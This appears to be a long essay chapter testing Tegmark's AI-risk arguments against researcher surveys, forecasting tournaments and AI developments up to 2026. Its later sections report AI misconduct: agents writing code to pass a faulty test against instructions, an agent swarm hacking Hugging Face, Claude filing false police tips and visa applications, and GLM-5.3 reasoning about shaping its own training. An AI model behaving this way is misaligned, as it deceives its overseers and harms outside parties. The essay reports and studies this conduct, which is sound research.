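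### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

In 2023, the date for occupations (the fourth row of the table) was 69 years later than the date for tasks (the third row), though the two should match, or nearly so. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job that way too. A difference in who answered can't explain the gap, because the surveys assigned people to the two questions at random.

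Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who got the question about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go.
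- Some may have imagined physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may have answered when employers would replace people, although the question asked only when machines could do the work.

The order of the questions seems the most promising of these explanations. People can easily say that machines will do "every task" when they aren't picturing a particular one, but thinking about a surgeon first makes it harder. The answers about AI researchers support this. In 2016 the median estimate for automating that job ranged from 80 years among respondents from Europe to 124 years among those from North America. Yet respondents as a whole gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task, which must include AI research, within 45 years.

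A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, the researchers asked half the respondents to name the years for fixed probabilities, and their answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. They asked the rest to give the probabilities for fixed years, and those answers put it 34 years away. The two questions are logically equivalent, and nobody knows which gives more accurate forecasts, so the researchers weight them equally. This gives the well-known date of 2047, rather than about 2040 or 2057.

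This affects Tegmark's argument about lead times. If safety research takes 30 years, it should already have started based on the answers about tasks, while the answers about occupations leave most of a century. The question about tasks is more relevant because Tegmark's argument concerns what machines can do. But many respondents may never have had a settled opinion on either question.

(They have at least been too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they expected to wait 22 years for AI that could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a collection of AI mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released three years later.)

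### The chance of extinction

Well-known people give very different estimates of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun at 0%, Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%. Some researchers at AI companies also give high estimates. According to Klainerman, one at OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

The typical conference author agrees with none of them. The 2023 survey included a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

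| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and last rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference in means is too large to be due to chance, given 1,321 answers to the general question and 661 to the one about control. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

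The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The median, which headlines report as "the 5% risk", describes a typical researcher's view. Someone calculating expected value who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean instead, which puts the risk at about 16%.

Although researchers' timelines shortened, the share who put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. About two-thirds of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

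It is also unclear what respondents have in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Several of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, such as the one where an AI keeps people like zoo animals, would count as disempowerment without killing anyone.

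Grace and colleagues also report other surveys with somewhat less alarming results. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of computational linguistics researchers agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. These results suggest that more than a few researchers take catastrophe seriously, but not that most expect one.

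### The people who didn't answer

The surveys could in theory be very misleading, because 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't take part. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If everyone who didn't respond would have given it less than 5%, the share among everyone contacted would be about 9%.

As precautions, the team described the topic in invitations only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, because a trial had shown that payment raised the response rate. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so few gave up when they reached the alarming ones. A 2025 survey by another group had more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

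The best evidence against serious selection bias comes from respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn others about such machines, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

This mostly answers the charge that worried activists inflated the result. It doesn't address researchers who refuse to take part because they think such questions are foolish. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why, and only 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI or attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common that attitude is.

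The surveys also have some connection to Tegmark's circle. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the published paper's acknowledgments include Tegmark and Tallinn, among many others. Grace replies that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on this and then bias the results to please the funders. Her team has also published the data and the full set of questions, so others can check for problems.

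### What researchers think should happen

The share of surveyed researchers who want more priority for AI safety research rose from 49% to 70%. Almost all of the rise came before 2022, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. Tegmark's campaign may have contributed, but the rise doesn't necessarily show more concern about existential risk, because the survey defines safety research broadly. The definition includes making systems easier to interpret and studying policies that would spread AI's benefits, as well as work on long-term existential risk. A researcher who cares only about unreliable medical software could answer "more."

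A question based on Stuart Russell's version of the control problem is a better test. Grace and colleagues first explained to respondents the worry that a very capable AI will follow people's instructions to the letter even when the result isn't what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They seem to accept much of the argument for goal alignment without accepting that work on it should come first.

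AAAI (2025) surveyed the wider AI community for a panel report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though people can hold this view and still expect AGI soon by another route. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people have a way to fully control such systems, a policy close to what Tegmark now wants.

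Opinion may since have moved towards Tegmark. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. In 2023, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but that question was about AI as a whole, so part of the increase may come from the wording.

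Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried.

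Sceptics might worry if they read more, but their scepticism could also be why they have read less, since people seldom study the literature on a danger they find implausible. Similarly, most people who know the technical vocabulary of astrology believe in it. Some of the best-known sceptics, including LeCun, know the arguments well and reject them.

Experts also disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports this disagreement in interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who work on the systems that might automate AI research.

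### A tournament between experts and skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 169 participants for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other existential risks. The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years.

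The tournament lasted from June to October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team of only specialists or only superforecasters, then joined a team that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

In their final forecasts, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument had hardly moved either group towards the other. The background material may have influenced both figures, since it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. If people anchored on that list, the specialists seem to have done so more than the superforecasters.

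The organisers tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. Their medians were much closer, at about 40% and 30% respectively, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed, as the sceptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that society would have time to adjust. Tegmark's case for urgency depends on almost exactly this point.

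Unlike an opinion survey, a forecasting tournament can be scored once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to have known answers. Both groups badly underestimated progress on the four questions about AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
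| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four questions. Each result by itself favours their view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. The combined ratio is perhaps nearer that range, and much smaller than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios, because multiplying them assumes the results are independent. They are far from independent, since the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, accounts for all four.

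This does not show that the specialists are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, and the specialists' forecasts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that the current trend would continue. Most importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were and how high they thought the long-run risks were.

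The next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May on when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of this by 2050. The median superforecaster's corresponding year was 2047, so superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do.

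A few weeks later, the panel forecast disasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median was 2% if AI progress is slow and systems in 2030 are no more than capable assistants. It was 10% if progress is rapid and systems in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the rapid case, their median for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

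These answers support Tegmark's view that speed makes AI more dangerous. They are less useful for his claim about billions of years, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave some seven billion people to rebuild. On Parfit's reasoning, extinction would be many times worse.

A conditional forecast also lets people who disagree about how fast AI will improve check whether they agree about the danger. Most surveys combine the two questions in one estimate. A researcher may give a 1% chance of extinction because she trusts engineers to control a superintelligence or because she doesn't expect anyone to build one, and these reasons justify very different research budgets.

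### From opinion to risk

Surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, and sometimes that is what matters. Grace's surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, although people often used to say that none did. She points out that if none did, the public would have a strong reason to relax. The surveys also show that Tegmark was close to the middle of his adopted field, even in 2016, in considering AGI possible within decades, but not in wanting to make its risks an overriding priority.

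But survey answers are still guesses. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in twenty such days. Nobody can check a 5% chance of extinction that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to calibrate their forecasts. Small changes in how a question is presented can also change the answers enormously. In a study by the tournament's organisers, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question listed examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

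Asking more people doesn't help if they all rely on the same arguments and the same few published numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Letting the models reason longer barely changed their estimates but made them less certain. The models learned from human-written text, quite possibly including reports of the survey, so their answer of 10% adds very little to what the surveyed researchers had already said.

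## What AI systems have done since 2017

Nine years of new AI systems have tested several of Tegmark's premises about what AI can do, although nobody can yet judge the accuracy of a forecast of extinction. Hanson is the natural critic to compare with Tegmark because he listed the premises in 2017 and said which ones he doubted. The record roughly supports Tegmark on what machines have learned to do and Hanson on how they gained those abilities.

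### Whether one method works for many tasks

Tegmark suspected that a fairly simple design could learn almost any skill, while Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised systems. The leading systems of 2026 are general. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks them on an index that weights office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning equally. In the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the tests of scientific research, 3D design and planning for robots, and came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge. If each skill needed its own specialised system, one model should not do so well at all of these.

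AI systems' abilities are still uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. They found that Astra was the best overall but bad at software engineering. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

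Real systems also became general in a different order from Prometheus, which excelled at programming AI before it could do much else. Language models first learned to converse, from an enormous amount of human text, and became useful for AI research years later. So Tegmark was right about generality, but Hanson correctly doubted that a system would first develop abstract intelligence and then learn each skill from modest data.

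### Whether AI can do AI research

An intelligence explosion needs machines that can improve AI. The best evidence that they can comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

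Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the material could help other developers. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are among the redactions, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust.

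If the doubling is real, it implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in stages. (She works at METR but took no part in this investigation.) A model's ability depends on training compute as well as on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so the researchers' work has to speed up by

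(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The two figures are encouragingly close, but the squaring depends on her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much, a speed-up of 3 to 5 would be enough.

Simpler measures are easy to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as much research. When code takes less work to write, engineers can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*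 (2026) cites a study covered by Ars Technica in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

The evidence on this premise, at least, favours Tegmark. Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose tools for building better tools never put his team far ahead, but Anthropic's tools do seem to be speeding up the people who build them. People still direct the research, though, and nobody has yet seen machines improve machines without human help, which is where the Prometheus story begins.

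### How fast ability has grown

Tegmark's fictional Prometheus redesigns itself within an hour. METR tracks the progress of real systems by the length of the programming tasks they can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a person. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, with 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At those rates, task length grows 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 times in a year. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might cause a sudden leap in 2025, but saw no very large jumps.

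This would not have surprised Tegmark, who says in a passage of *Life 3.0* quoted by Hanson on Overcoming Bias that he had seen "fairly steady progress" in AI for a long time. His argument was about what would happen once machines could design AI, and the shrinking doubling times are what one would expect as that begins. In the equation dy/dt = k·yᵖ, where y is ability, shrinking doubling times mean that p is above 1. But companies were also spending more each year, which could shorten the doubling time without any self-improvement. Task length is hard to interpret as a measure of ability, too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what length would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite length would.

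Outsiders could miss an acceleration in AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected. Virani (2026) reports in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that in September 2026 OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later. That equals about a century of nonstop work by one agent. Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution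 of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The record on speed favours neither man. Progress has taken years rather than a weekend, as Hanson expected. But he placed the great economic transition within the next few centuries, and a decade of this kind of growth makes that timeline look very long.

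### Whether one team pulled ahead

The leading AI companies of 2026 are almost level, unlike the Omega team in *Life 3.0*, which has no close rival. On 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second with about 62 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Three weeks earlier Google's best model had scored only 50.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October the best of them trailed the leading model by 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been 3 points before Artificial Analysis revised the index to rely mostly on private questions, so part of the increase may come from the revision.

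A capability that a company holds back doesn't stay exclusive for long. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also singled out GLM-5.3's cyber abilities among open-weight models.

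So far, leads have been modest and information has leaked, much as Hanson predicted. A five-month lead is only about one doubling at the 2025 pace, but it would matter far more if AI made research ten times faster. The danger might then come from theft as well as from the leader. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Patel in *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (2026) that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

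### How much data and hardware it took

Hanson complained that Prometheus conquers the world without vast hardware or large collections of examples, and on this premise the record clearly favours him. AlphaGo Zero briefly made the premise look reasonable, but language models then needed much of the world's text and data centres that are among its largest buildings. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

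These costs affect the Omega story more than Tegmark's broader argument. A company with commitments on that scale needs investors, suppliers and power stations, so it can hardly operate in secret. But very few companies can afford to compete, so power could still end up in a few hands. An ability also becomes much cheaper once somebody has created it. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task.

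### Whether systems do things their makers did not intend

Some actions by AI systems have affected people outside the companies that developed them. According to reports from The Verge collected by AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic found that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. In response, the company cut its internal tests off from the live internet.

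In a more alarming case, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents working together, called a swarm, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra and two co-authors investigated the hack for the safety groups METR and Redwood Research. Patel published his interview with her, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

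Judging by the title of his November interview on his institute's podcast, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, Tegmark treats rogue swarms as evidence about losing control. Agents that break into another company's systems can fairly be described as out of control, but people found out and investigated, so the loss was temporary. Tegmark's claim about the long-run future requires an irreversible loss of control.

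Incidents also show little about what causes such behaviour or how common it is, so experiments are more useful for that. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected.

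The table gives results from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
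| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

Vaid traced the 33% to a single sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, but when teams with an empty record did not get it, only 4 of 68 did. The agents seem to have taken this sentence as permission to cheat, and some said so in their reasoning. Seeing a teammate cheat also showed them how to do it, which may be why many copied even a cheat that had been rejected.

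Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating by the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

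These effects are large, but they do not show that the agents had acquired a lasting goal of cheating. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% that did so after an empty record. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The behaviour looks more like copying an approved shortcut than pursuing a secret plan. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

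Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This somewhat supports LeCun's belief that engineers can build obedient systems. However, an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A different finding comes closer to Tegmark's worry about goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions could affect its later training. For example, it may reason that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the habit. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. The tests did not mention training, and nobody had asked the model to think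 about it. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of attempts to work out what would earn a reward.

So far GLM-5.3 appears to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers want. Tegmark noted in 2014 that a safe AI would have to keep its goals. The same reasoning would be dangerous in a model with bad goals, because it could behave well during training to keep them. Tegmark also raises this possibility in *Life 3.0*, in a passage on AI descendants that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias. He asks whether robot children who seem to share our values might be "just playing along". Højmark and Newman found one ingredient of such deception but did not find the deception itself.

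The record supports at least the modest form of Tegmark's premise. AI systems regularly do things their makers forbade, though nobody has shown one pursuing a long-term goal against its makers' wishes. Hanson argued in his review that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems and then work to prevent variations on them. By that rule, the work should be under way, because the problems are now concrete.

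### What forecasters expect now

METR's report caused a rush of new forecasts. The best known came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably be the year when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

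Their calculation starts from METR's estimates. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI alone is speeding it up by about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extend several trends:

- Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.
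- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027.
- Their own full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

The dates agree fairly well, but they all depend heavily on data about one company. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is more accurate and AI's share is still 80%, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The forecast has also changed before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the easier milestone of automating programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

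Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median of 2040. He and Kokotajlo discussed the difference with Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and they disagreed mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, but better AI finds ways to use the same chips more efficiently. That produces still better AI, and so on until a decade of progress fits into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

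Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether p, in Tegmark's argument, stays above 1 when the number of chips stops growing. METR's report does not settle this, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period it studied. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far too much data, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a powerful feedback loop is too limited. The record so far supports Erdil, since the big advances have needed more data and hardware, but nobody has yet seen fully automated researchers try to make progress without such increases.

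| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

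These dates are much earlier than 2047, the date conference authors gave in 2023. They are not independent, because many of the people who revised their forecasts in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) were reacting to the same report. But even Erdil's date would leave only 14 years for research that Tegmark thought might take 30.

### From present systems to superintelligence

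Evidence from current systems can refute some reassuring claims about AI. Vaid's agents broke a written rule without any survival instinct or thirst for power, so an AI does not need human-like motives to disobey. They also cheated far more in teams than alone, so a company testing one agent at a time could miss the problem. The experiments also show which remedies work on current models. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

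Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a system that people can switch off may behave well whether it has good goals or just no better option. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems are mostly pleasant to deal with. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. A low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from models that are improving twice as fast as before.

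Christiano told Patel that fixing the flaws that let models cheat and building better graders should help for the next few model generations. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then be relying on AI systems to make their successors safe without being certain of those systems' goals, which is close to the Omega team's predicament.

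Vaid could count the cheats because he knew which test was faulty. People supervising a superintelligence may not know which of its answers are wrong. A computer can check a 76,000-line mathematical proof even if nobody has read it, but no comparable program can check a plan for running a country.

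## Letters, grants and research agendas: whether research priorities changed

In 2014, Tegmark and his three co-authors complained that hardly anyone studied how to control AI, and they could name only four non-profit institutes doing serious work on it. By 2026, about one in twelve papers at the leading machine-learning conferences was about AI safety, and foundations were giving the field hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Tegmark's institute played a real part in the early growth, but most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release, from researchers with no recorded tie to any safety organisation.

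### Puerto Rico and the first letter

The Future of Life Institute's first big project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the research directors of Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell. To encourage candid discussion, the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Sessions covered jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk were among the speakers at another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

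An open letter followed on 11 January. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, and the total has since reached 11,251. The signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The impressive list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes people who reject Tegmark's larger claim, such as Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. A year later, Etzioni used a poll to argue that experts don't see superintelligence as a threat. They could sign because the letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or the far future. The letter is good evidence that leading researchers thought safety research worthwhile, but no evidence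 that they thought the next few decades would decide the fate of life in the universe.

### The research agenda

The letter came with a longer list of research problems, later published as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The short-term part of the list covers jobs, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and technical work on making systems reliable.

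One short-term technical problem is "validity", or making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. A safety proof usually has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can do very well by dumping the same dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, so its makers should have required a clean floor instead. Vaid's agents, which wrote code to pass a faulty test instead of code that worked, behaved in much the same way eleven years later.

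The long-term part is about systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One problem it covers is how to keep the ability to switch such a system off, since the system, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, may have a reason to avoid being stopped. Russell and colleagues suggest looking for goals or decision procedures that would remove this reason. They call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist shutdown or a change of task.

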